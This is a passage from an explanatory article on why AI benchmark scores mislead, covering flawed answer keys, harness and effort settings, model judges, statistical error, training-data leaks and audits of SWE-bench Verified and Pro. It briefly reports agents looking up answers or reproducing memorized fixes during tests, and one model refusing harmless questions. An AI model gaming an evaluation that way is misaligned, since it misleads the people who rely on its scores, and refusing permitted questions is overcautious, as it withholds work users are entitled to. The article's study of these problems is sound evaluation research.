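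Its final score, with web access, was 49 out of 50. It failed only on a problem that no model solved, which gives a curve and requires a differential equation that produces it. Chandra and colleagues admit that the solution involves some play on the wording of the question.

Astra attempted all 50 problems for about $116, while a world expert without AI might need up to a day for each. Benchmark makers can therefore afford to check every item before release by comparing a model's answer with the expert's. This check works best when the answer is a long decimal or a large number that nobody could reach by luck, because two matching answers are then very probably right. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong, and a person has to find out which.

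When a model disagrees with the reference answer, checkers should not automatically assume the model is right. The model was wrong in 8 of the 98 physics cases that Ansari and colleagues examined. The team also looked separately at questions that GPT-5.6-Sol kept missing, one of which asked for the sum of three quantities. In all four attempts, the model correctly found the quantities to be 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals. A rule that automatically replaced the reference answer whenever the model gave the same answer four times would have put an error into the answer key.

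Rechecking only the questions that the best model fails can also bias the answer key. Errors that the expert and the model share stay in the key, and an expert who has just read a fluent solution may accept it too quickly. Some TheoPhysEval contributors had used AI tools to work out their original answers, so their agreement with a model was not always independent. Benchmark makers could reduce these problems by also rechecking a random sample of undisputed items and by not telling reviewers which answer came from a model.

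### Checking hidden items

FutureHouse and the Yale team could audit Humanity's Last Exam without permission because its questions and answers are public. FutureHouse published its findings about six months after the benchmark appeared. Outsiders can see only 12 of FrontierMath's problems, so users had to wait for Epoch AI to check the rest. Epoch AI found the errors and published the result, although it reflected badly on its own work. The repairs came more than a year after the lower tiers were complete.

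Public items don't always get repaired. Ansari and colleagues found 86 flawed physics questions more than a year after FutureHouse had criticized the chemistry and biology questions. Owners of private items can also use models to check them, but this usually means sending a developer's model the reference answers as well as the questions.

Disputes over a benchmark's answers are hard to settle when the answers are hidden, as they are for CritPt. Its questions are available, but Ansari and colleagues could not get the official answers, so physicists on the team worked out their own for 56 of the challenges. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% against these answers, before the team had repaired any of the questions. The model's official score was 32.3% on 70 challenges. The 14 challenges the team did not cover cannot explain the gap, because even if the model failed all of them, its official score on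 the other 56 would be only about 40%.

Differences in tools and settings may explain part of the gap. The rest must come from errors in the official key, the new key or the marking, and nobody can tell which without access to the official answers.

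## Running the models and scoring their answers

Two testers can give a model the same questions, use the same answer key, and still report different scores. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of FrontierMath. Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%, as Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*.

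OpenAI may have used a better harness, more computing power or a different set of problems (180 instead of Epoch AI's 290), according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The models differed too. ARC Prize, which had tested o3 before its release, said that every released version was smaller than the one it tested, BusinessGhana reported. OpenAI's 25% score may well have been accurate for a system that it never sold.

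Gaps this large are unusual on simpler tests. Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores for eight developers' models with its own results, and the largest difference was 2.8 points, which is within the margin of error. For one of the eight, Mistral, the published score came from a third party. Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch AI's, but chance alone would produce six or more about one time in seven. GPQA Diamond is multiple-choice and needs no tools, so few settings can differ between testers.

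### Prompts, effort and attempts

Epoch AI found that four public versions of the GPQA Diamond test each worded the prompt differently. Their default temperatures, which control how randomly a model picks its words, ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on one open model, its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the test has only 198 questions, so the difference could be due to chance. Temperature alone seems to matter little. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), changing temperature and a related setting moved three models' accuracy on tests such as BBQ by 0.3 to 1.3 points.

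Some models are more sensitive to the prompt than others. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on competition mathematics using a short prompt from the model's developer that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without that prompt, scores were 5–10% lower, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Testers therefore have to choose between using one prompt for every model and using the prompt that suits each model best.

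Reasoning effort, a setting for how much work a model does before it answers, can matter far more. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of data-analysis agents, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 32.6 at low effort and 59.5 at extra-high, so a score on a test like this means little without its effort level. But more effort doesn't always help. When Sun, Kwon and colleagues raised GPT-5.6-Sol from high to extra-high effort on Terminal-Bench in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved before. They ran each task only once per level, so chance may explain the drop.

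Scores also depend on how many attempts count. The usual measure, pass@1, is the chance of success on a single try, while pass@*k* counts an item as solved if any of *k* tries succeeds. GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems in the first version of FrontierMath's top tier in each of two runs, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The two sets of six were not identical, so its pass@2 was eight problems, or 17%. (Developers can get a similar boost by testing many variants of a model and reporting the best.)

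### Tools, limits and faults

On tests for agents, the harness also supplies the tools and determines how much of its earlier work the model can see. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the coding test SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). Epoch AI reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified differed between harnesses by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

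Most comparisons of harnesses use a single run of each, so some of the difference may be luck. To check this, Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified and also reran models with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harness changed a median of 13% of outcomes, and so did rerunning with nothing changed. On 445 other tasks, Claude Code and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models.

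Scores still differed a lot for some pairings of model and harness. With one Qwen model, a third harness, OpenCode, scored 8 to 9 points below the others, apparently because it did not let the model continue answers that hit a length limit. With a DeepSeek model, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks. So no standard correction would make scores from different harnesses comparable.

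Testers also limit how many tokens (pieces of text) a model can use and how long its code can run. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* allows up to 1 million tokens per problem, counting both what the model reads and what it writes. A model that reaches 660,000 must submit an answer in its next message. Each piece of code it runs along the way has the same 30-second limit as its final answer. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI sets a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens, and it lists token budgets among the likely reasons its scores there are lower than other testers'.

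Computer memory is easier to overlook. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running one Claude model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest limit. On one task, some models start by installing a large set of data-analysis packages, and under the strictest limit they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Anthropic suggests doubting any lead of less than 3 points on such tests unless the set-ups are known to match.

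Outside testers usually reach a model through an API, a service that takes requests over the internet, and these services can fail. When Epoch AI ran the same open models through many providers, some refused requests because there were too many, and others returned empty or cut-off answers. One provider never received the reasoning-effort setting, so performance was the same at low, medium and high effort. Providers handled new models worst, and those are the models people most want tested.

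A tester can catch many of these faults by first reproducing a known score. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own servers and matched their developers' GPQA Diamond results.

### Marking the answers

Exact match takes little compute and gives the same answer the same mark every time, but a model can score below chance if its answers are in the wrong format. According to Epoch AI, Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond, where random guessing would get 25%, because it often failed to put its answer in the required format.

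Most coding benchmarks run the model's program against a suite of tests. The tests cover only what their writers thought to check, so a faulty program can pass, and a correct one can fail if it works in a way they didn't anticipate. The grading software can also break. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), two harnesses gave agents a copy of Node, a program for running JavaScript, that differed from the grader's. In 13 trials, the grader crashed after an agent rebuilt a component with the copy it had been given.

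For reports and other long answers, many benchmarks use a rubric, a list of requirements that the work should meet. On GDP.pdf, a set of questions about long documents, Artificial Analysis gives credit only if an answer meets every requirement. If a rubric has ten independent requirements and a model meets each one 95% of the time, it will pass only about 60% of tasks under this rule, but score 95% with partial credit. Work can also meet every requirement and still be poor, as the Remote Labor Index found with amateurish designs.

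Human graders can notice such problems, but they are slow and make careless mistakes. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) had people answer 315 questions meant to be easy. Of the 1,260 responses, 248 were wrong, and a reviewer blamed the person rather than the question for 244 of those errors. When asked to list the capital letters in a sentence, three out of four people missed a letter or added one. Grading hundreds of answers takes the same kind of attention, although these people were answering questions rather than grading.

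Using another model to judge the answers, as Epoch AI does for its mock AIME, avoids many formatting problems. But the judge has to be good enough at the subject to recognize a correct answer in an unfamiliar form.

### Omni-MATH-2

*Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, January 2026) measured how much the choice of judge matters. It used Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. A mathematician reviewed them all, repaired flawed problems where possible, and set aside those without a single checkable answer. Five models attempted the remaining 4,181 problems, and two judges marked the same answers: Omni-Judge, a small model that Omni-MATH's makers had trained for the purpose, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

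| Model | Score from Omni-Judge | Score from GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro ranked third with one judge and first with the other. Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the examined cases where the benchmark itself was not at fault. Usually it had misjudged whether two expressions were equal. For example, it rejected (3 + √93)/6 because the reference answer was written as 1/2 + √93/6.

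The 96.4% applies only to the 338 disagreements, which were about 8% of GPT-5's answers. GPT-5's total changed by only one point, or about 44 problems, so Omni-Judge must have rejected about 190 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted and accepted about 150 that GPT-5 mini rejected. Omni-Judge's mistakes nearly cancelled out for GPT-5 but lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by 6.5 points, so testers can't assume that a weak judge affects all models' scores equally.

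The better judge, GPT-5 mini, also made mistakes. One problem is to find all pairs of positive integers *m* and *n* for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The reference answer lists four pairs, but there are infinitely many, including 9 and 2 (17 divides 85). GPT-5 found all of them, but GPT-5 mini marked that answer wrong because it had been instructed to trust the reference. The audit covered only disagreements between the judges, so it could not reveal errors that both made.

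### The standard error

Even with perfect marking, a score depends on which items happen to be in the test. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* items right, the standard error of its accuracy is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). (The version used earlier for the AIME divides by *n* − 1, which makes little difference.)

The top tier of FrontierMath now has 43 problems. Two are public, so Epoch AI scores models on the other 41, each worth 2.4 points. For a model that scores 90%, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/41), or 4.7 points. The 95% interval, about two standard errors either way, runs from 81% to 99%. A model that scores 85% would have solved only two fewer problems. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 900 problems.

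Testers can detect differences between two models somewhat better by comparing them item by item, because both face the same hard and easy problems. Small tests still miss real differences. Liu and Han calculate that with 45 tasks, a gap of a dozen points between two harnesses would be statistically significant only about half the time.

The formula understates uncertainty when scores are close to 100%. CAISI lists GPT-5.5 at "100.0 ± 0.0" on a set of 30 mathematics problems, because the standard error is zero when *p* = 1. But a model that fails one problem in ten would have a 4% chance of solving all 30.

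Repeated runs remove only some of the random error in a score. Let *q* be a model's chance of solving a particular item, *n* the number of items, and *K* the number of runs. The square of the standard error is the variance of *q* across items divided by *n*, plus the average of *q*(1 − *q*) divided by *nK*. More runs shrink only the second part. If a model had a 90% chance on every one of the 41 problems, 16 runs would cut the standard error from 4.7 points to 1.2. If the model always solved the same 90% and always failed the rest, 16 runs would not reduce the standard error.

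Items that share a source also carry less information than the same number of unrelated items. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 software projects, and a model that has learned one project well may do well on all the tasks from that project. When items come in groups of *m* and the results within each group have a correlation of *r*, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*). In Humanity's First Exam, which has groups of four similar questions, *r* was between 0.09 and 0.20 for the top 12 models, so the standard error is 13% to 26% larger than the simple formula gives.

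### Humanity's First Exam

Google released this benchmark in November 2026 and tested its own models on it, so the benchmark isn't independent, but it shows how much a finding can depend on the metric. It has 136 families of questions, each with one simple question and three close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

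Kelly and colleagues ran each model six times on every question. Their strictest metric is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers. If *c* of the six answers to a question are correct, the chance that four chosen at random are all correct is C(*c*,4)/C(6,4), where C(*a*,*b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. This chance is 1 for six correct answers, 1/3 for five and 1/15 for four. The team multiplied the chances for the four questions in each family, then averaged the products over the families.

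| Model | Right on a single try | Right every time, across repeats and variants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Average | 96.9% | 85.8% |

All five models scored 100% on a third metric, which requires only one correct answer among the 16. The same answers could therefore be reported as a score of 100%, 97% or 86%, depending on the metric. The strict metric also widens the gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the strict metric.

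Requiring 16 correct answers will produce lower scores than single tries, but the drop doesn't necessarily mean that a model is erratic. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on the strict metric. If its mistakes had been random, its strict score would have been only about 70%, but it kept failing the same few questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times.

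These figures also don't measure how often models fail at everyday tasks, because the makers kept only questions that at least one of their trial models had failed. There is also no human score to compare with the 86%, because people answered only the original questions, not the variants, and had one try at each. They got 91% of the original questions in the final set right.

Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time. Kelly and colleagues counted these refusals as failures, which is reasonable for harmless questions, and this lowered the model's strict score by 4.4 points.

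### Answers within reach

Agents sometimes find the answer to a task instead of working it out. A coding task may come with the project's history, which can include the real fix, and an agent with web access may find the fix or the benchmark online. Evaluators check for this by reading records of what the agent opened and searched for. They also rerun the test after deleting the history and blocking the network or allowing only approved sites. When Sun and colleagues reran SWE-bench Pro this way, GPT-5.6-Sol's score at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

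Letting models search the web is sometimes appropriate. Epoch AI has allowed searches on FrontierMath because the problems are private and looking up papers is a normal part of research.

### The cost of a run

Running the full Artificial Analysis index cost $9,940 for Claude Fable 5 and $4,970 for Claude Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder. These figures cover model usage but not staff time. The cost depends heavily on the model's effort setting. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 at maximum effort for $3.76 per task, and 65 at the next level down for $2.72, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Its lowest setting used about an eleventh as much output and scored 58.

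Research-level tests can cost more. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave each of five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem for 68 open mathematics problems, or up to $20,400 per system for a single run. Repeating the test 16 times, as Epoch AI usually does with GPQA Diamond, would cost up to $326,400 per system.

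## Publishing the test items: what it gains and how scores become inflated

When a benchmark's items are public, anyone who can afford to run it can do so without asking the owner for permission. A student can test a new model on the day it comes out, and rivals can check the score its developer announced.

### What outsiders do with open items

One open test can support a great deal of research. CIFAR-10 is a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs, trucks and ships. According to *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, more than 15,000 papers report results on it. Researchers often tried new network designs on CIFAR-10 first, because it took little computing power, and moved only the promising ones to ImageNet. An owner who had to run every test on request could hardly have kept up with that many experiments.

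Publishing the items also lets outsiders find mistakes, as FutureHouse and the Yale team did in Humanity's Last Exam. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes how another outsider audited every public task in SWE-bench Pro and judged 15–24% of them unsolvable. Some tasks were ambiguous, and others required details such as the exact name of a class. The auditor reported this to the project and got no reply. But anyone could repeat the audit, and OpenAI later found even more broken tasks.

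Readers can also see why a model failed. In one SWE-bench Pro task, the description asks for a single space but the test expects two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. A model can't see the test, so it fails if it follows the instructions, but a reader can open the test file and find the mismatch.

### Routes to an inflated score

Scores are inflated most directly when the training data contains a word-for-word copy of an item and its answer. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment on MMLU in which testers blanked out one answer option. GPT-4 supplied the missing text 57% of the time, which is hard to do without having seen the question.

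Paraphrases and translations of a test item contain the same answer in different words. In one GSM8K problem, James writes a 3-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the model must work out how many pages he writes in a year (624). A French version about Marie and her cousins could teach a model the answer without sharing any English phrase with the original. Wohnig and colleagues also repeat an allegation that Meta's Llama 4 gained from paraphrased test items planted in its training data, but they offer no evidence of their own.

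Developers can also train on material that resembles the test without copying it. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method for choosing such web documents. The method represents the meaning of sampled documents and benchmark examples as lists of numbers, then scores each document by how close it is to the examples. Even the top-ranked documents had a similarity to the nearest example of only about 0.5 out of a maximum of 1, so they were not copies. Whether this counts as gaming depends on whether the model also improves at things the benchmark doesn't test.

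Finally, an agent may look up the answer during the test. This can inflate the score of even a model that is older than the benchmark, because the answer doesn't have to be in its training data. Lookup probably explains much of GPT-5.6-Sol's 18-point drop in the stricter rerun of SWE-bench Pro.

### How much a leak adds

Suppose a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's items without having seen them, but 20% of the items have leaked into its training data and it recalls the answers to 95% of those. Its score is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 95 = 67%, which is 7 points too high.

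In general, if *a* is the true accuracy, *L* the leaked share and *r* the share of leaked items that the model gets right, the score is (1 − *L*)*a* + *Lr*. The inflation is *L*(*r* − *a*), so the same leak helps weak models most:

| True accuracy | Score with a fifth of items leaked | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 43% | 13 points |
| 60% | 67% | 7 points |
| 80% | 83% | 3 points |
| 90% | 91% | 1 point |

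Small leaks can change a ranking. For the 60% model to overtake an uncontaminated rival that scores 65%, a little over a seventh of the items must leak, or five problems on a 30-item test like the AIME. The formula assumes that the leaked items are as hard as the others. If the model would have solved most of them anyway, the inflation is smaller. Outsiders can't simply subtract the inflation from a score, because they rarely know either *L* or *r*.

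### Looking for leaks

A developer can search its training data for text that overlaps with the test and delete what it finds. The usual filter matches shared runs of words, so it misses paraphrases and translations. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more thorough check, which compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from benchmarks including GSM8K, AIME 2025 and Terminal-Bench to find identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. But a team that builds on somebody else's model can't search that model's original training data, and outsiders usually can't search a commercial model's training data at all.

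A canary string is a long random code that a benchmark's owner puts in every file of the test. BIG-bench, a large collaborative set of language tasks, introduced the idea. Developers can remove documents containing the code from their training data, and testers can ask a finished model to complete the code from its first few characters. If the model succeeds, it has trained on some document containing the code, but that document may have held none of the test items. The filter also misses copies of a question that leave out the code, such as in a forum post, and it works only if developers use it.

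Another method uses the order in which the items appear in the published file. If the order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file is no more likely to give it the highest probability than any other order. The tester joins the items in the published order, computes the probability the model assigns to the whole text, and does the same for, for example, 99 random orders. With an uncontaminated model, the published order would be the most probable of the 100 only 1 time in 100. The test doesn't detect copies that appeared singly or in a different order. It also requires the model's probabilities for a given text, which many commercial services don't provide.

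None of these methods measures how much a leak raised the score. To measure that, a tester can write a twin test, meaning a new set of items as similar to the old ones as possible, and see whether models do worse on it.

### GSM1k

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) spent about $180,000 doing this for GSM8K at Scale AI. They showed paid writers three GSM8K problems at a time and asked for new ones that needed the same number of steps. Writers could not use chatbots. A second group solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded problems where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed all the checks. The team then dropped more problems so that the answers matched GSM8K's in size, which left 1,205.

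The two tests seem to be about equally hard. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new problem picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 new ones. Two models that predate GSM8K, and so could not have trained on it, also scored about the same on both tests.

Some of the models from 2023 and 2024 did much worse on the new problems:

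| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 87.2% | 84.6% | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 |

The standard error of the gap is about 2 points for models that score near 50% and 1 point for GPT-4o. The gap also depends on the prompt. With a second prompt, Llama 3 8B Instruct's gap fell to 2.3 points, while Math-Shepherd's was 7.4. The general pattern is therefore more reliable than the figure for any one model.

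Leaked items explain only part of the gap. For each model, the team computed the average log-probability per character that the model assigned to GSM8K's test problems, which should be higher if the model has seen them. This average had a correlation of only 0.36 with the gap. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but assigned the problems a fairly low probability. The team suspects that its training on synthetic data passed on information about how to solve GSM8K problems, even if it never saw the problems themselves. Conversely, Llemma's developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data for this family of open mathematics models, yet the models showed almost no gap.

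The strongest models had no clear gap either, but this doesn't prove that their training data was clean. If GPT-4o's true accuracy was 93% and it had perfectly memorized a fifth of GSM8K, its score would have risen by only 1.4 points, too little to distinguish from chance variation. Twin tests detect leaks best when models still get many items wrong.

### SWE-bench Verified

The most important recent case is SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023 and has much harder tasks. Each task combines a bug report or feature request with the tests that accompanied the real change to the code. The model receives the report or request and the old code, but not the tests. To pass, its change must satisfy tests that failed before and must not break anything that worked.

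Many of the SWE-bench tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks. In August 2024 it released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that passed the review. Other developers adopted it, and its scores became a standard measure of coding ability in announcements of new models. OpenAI also used it to track risks from its own models.

By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

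In 49 of these, the tests required details that the description did not specify. One task is to change a diagram tool, but its tests load a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In 26 more, the tests checked for extra features. One description covers one fault in a mathematics library, but the tests cover three. The other seven had various problems.

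The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that its model often failed. But the 82 tasks are still 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%. The best models scored less than 3 points below that.

GPT-5.2 had nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django, the web framework used in the task, had added this parameter around version 4.1. Memorization raises scores especially on faulty tests like this one. When a test requires a name that the description doesn't give, a model that hasn't seen the solution will almost never pass, so nearly every memorized answer adds to the score.

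OpenAI then looked for memorized tasks more systematically. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, real fix and tests, and had it question three models about the task for up to 15 turns. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one task from a fragment of its description. Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected line of code and its position in the file from only a task's identification number.

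The published example for Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker evidence. The model reproduced a comment from an astronomy library word for word, but that comment was already in the old code, which every model can read during the test. OpenAI concluded that all three models had trained on at least some of the problems and solutions. It did not publish the number of tasks affected or estimate how many points the models gained.

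OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI is not a neutral judge, because it competes with Anthropic and Google, but its evidence also counted against its own model. Hiding the 500 tasks would not have prevented the problem, because the code, discussions and fixes were on the web before the benchmark existed. OpenAI therefore also called for more tests with original, privately written tasks.

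Until such tests were ready, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, where its search had found fewer and milder signs of memorization. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks then reached 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026) dates the withdrawal to 8 July 2026.

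The 80.3% score is suspiciously high. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 27.4% of the tasks broken. The tests were too lax in 4.1% of all tasks, and another 23.3% had flaws that could make a correct solution fail. A model that failed all of that 23.3% could score no more than 76.7%, so the best models must have passed some of them by guessing, remembering or looking up what the tests required.

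### Inflated scores and sound rankings

Moritz Hardt argues that benchmarks were never good at producing scores that hold up elsewhere, and that their main scientific value is in the rankings. His essay describes ImageNot, a set of noisy web images that researchers built to be similar to ImageNet in size but as different as possible otherwise. When they trained the main network designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

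Leaks need not change the ranking of models if they affect every model equally. When *L* and *r* are the same for all models, the score (1 − *L*)*a* + *Lr* still rises with true accuracy, *a*. If a fifth of the items have leaked, a 10-point gap in true accuracy between two models becomes an 8-point gap in their scores, but the better model still scores higher.

Today's models, however, have had different amounts of training relevant to any given test. Hardt compares this to an exam in which a weaker student who crammed may beat a stronger one who didn't. He proposes giving every model the same training just before the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) tried this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, using 61 open models and 24 benchmarks that come with training examples. For each benchmark, they trained every model further on the training set, chose its best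 version using a separate validation set, and then ran the test.

They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average ordered 24% of model pairs differently before the practice and 12% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

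Another result makes it less likely that the practice simply imposed a ranking of its own. The team measured how well the models predicted text from 2025, which was too new to be in their training data. Among models not trained to follow instructions, the ranking on this measure before the practice closely matched the benchmark rankings after it (τ = 0.78).

Rankings can agree and still be wrong, and these models were fairly easy to rank because they ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the main factor behind their scores tracked the amount of computing used to train them. Telling apart several leading models of similar strength is harder. The method also measures something different from an ordinary test. LM-Harmony, a leaderboard that uses it, ranks models by their potential after further training, which is useful to a company that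 plans to adapt a model but less so to someone who will use it as it is.

Giving models equal practice requires suitable practice material, which many tests lack. The AIME has no official training set, and MMLU's training set consists largely of reading comprehension, although the test measures knowledge. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) found that the choice of practice data changed one small model's accuracy on a mathematics test by more than 16 points.

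One proposed method needs only one item with an answer. The model first trains on that item to learn the format. It then attempts the test questions many times without seeing the answers, and training rewards it for agreeing with its own most common answer. Other researchers had trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model to reason better, and the reported scores averaged 27 points above the original's. After every model had been trained with the proposed method, the gap almost vanished, so most of the reported gain came from familiarity with this kind of test. However, versions that had learned from the answers of DeepSeek's much stronger R1 model kept some of their lead.

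Equal practice could also change what developers do. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a 2026 conference paper, models benchmarking as a game in which the benchmark's designer sets the rules and developers then decide how much to spend preparing for the test. Under ordinary rules the game has no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer could do better by changing only its own spending. If the designer first gives every model the same tuning, extra preparation brings little advantage, and under mild conditions the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which the models are ranked by their underlying quality.

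### When only some developers had the items

Equal practice doesn't help much if one developer's model has memorized actual test items. Suppose a clean model has a true accuracy of 65%. A rival has a true accuracy of 60%, but it has memorized a fifth of the items and gets 95% of those right, so it scores 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 95 = 67%. If practice on other problems raises both true accuracies by 5 points, the clean model scores 70% and the rival scores 0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 95 = 71%, so the weaker model still leads. Giving every developer the test items would remove the advantage, but the test would then largely measure memory.

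The method also requires access that independent evaluators seldom have. To train a model further, they need its weights (its parameters) or a training service from the developer. Companies do not release the weights of the leading commercial models, whose rankings attract the most attention.

Benchmark suites offer some protection, because a developer may need the items from many tests to reach the top. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many, using 22 models' results on MMLU's 57 subjects and assuming that training on a subject's items puts a model first in that subject. If the leaderboard averages the scores, the median model would need to train on 16 subjects to come first overall. If it averages the share of rivals that a model beats in each subject, the median rises to 44.5.

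The second rule is harder to exploit because beating a rival by 40 points counts no more than beating it by one. A suite's owner can therefore adopt it to make a one-sided leak less useful while keeping all the items public. The rule does not protect a stand-alone benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified, where a developer with the answers needs to train on only one test.

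## Keeping test items hidden

The owner of a stand-alone benchmark can keep its items off the web so that nobody trains on them by accident. But the leading commercial models run only on computers that their developers or cloud partners control, so testing one normally means sending the questions to the people who would gain most from knowing them.

### Who can see what

Benchmark owners hide different things from different people:

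| Arrangement | Example | What the public can see | What a tested developer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully private set | ARC-AGI-2's private set | No tasks | No tasks |
| Unpublished set, sent to commercial models | ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set | No tasks | Questions |
| Public sample with a private core | FrontierMath | 12 of 338 problems | Questions |
| Held-out answers | CritPt | All questions | Questions |

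Evaluators often use "private" more loosely than this. Artificial Analysis marks AA-Briefcase as private, but it still has to send the tasks to every commercial model it tests. The same goes for FrontierMath and for the Remote Labor Index. (OpenAI, which paid for FrontierMath, has also had separate access to many of the problems.)

With held-out answers, only the answer key is secret. A tester runs a model on CritPt's physics challenges, collects the answers and sends them to the official grading server, which compares them with the key. The answers can be numbers, formulas or short Python functions. Artificial Analysis uses this server to grade models on a hard subset of CritPt's second version (40 of its 70 challenges), with five tries per challenge. CritPt's owners don't have to run or pay for anyone's model, and readers can judge whether a published challenge is clear.

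A secret answer key protects a benchmark only while the questions are hard to solve. The physicists in Ansari and colleagues' audit worked out their own answers to 56 CritPt challenges. A developer could hire experts to do the same and train a model on the results. Withholding the answers keeps developers from training on the key by accident, but it only slows down those determined to cheat.

### ARC-AGI's three sets

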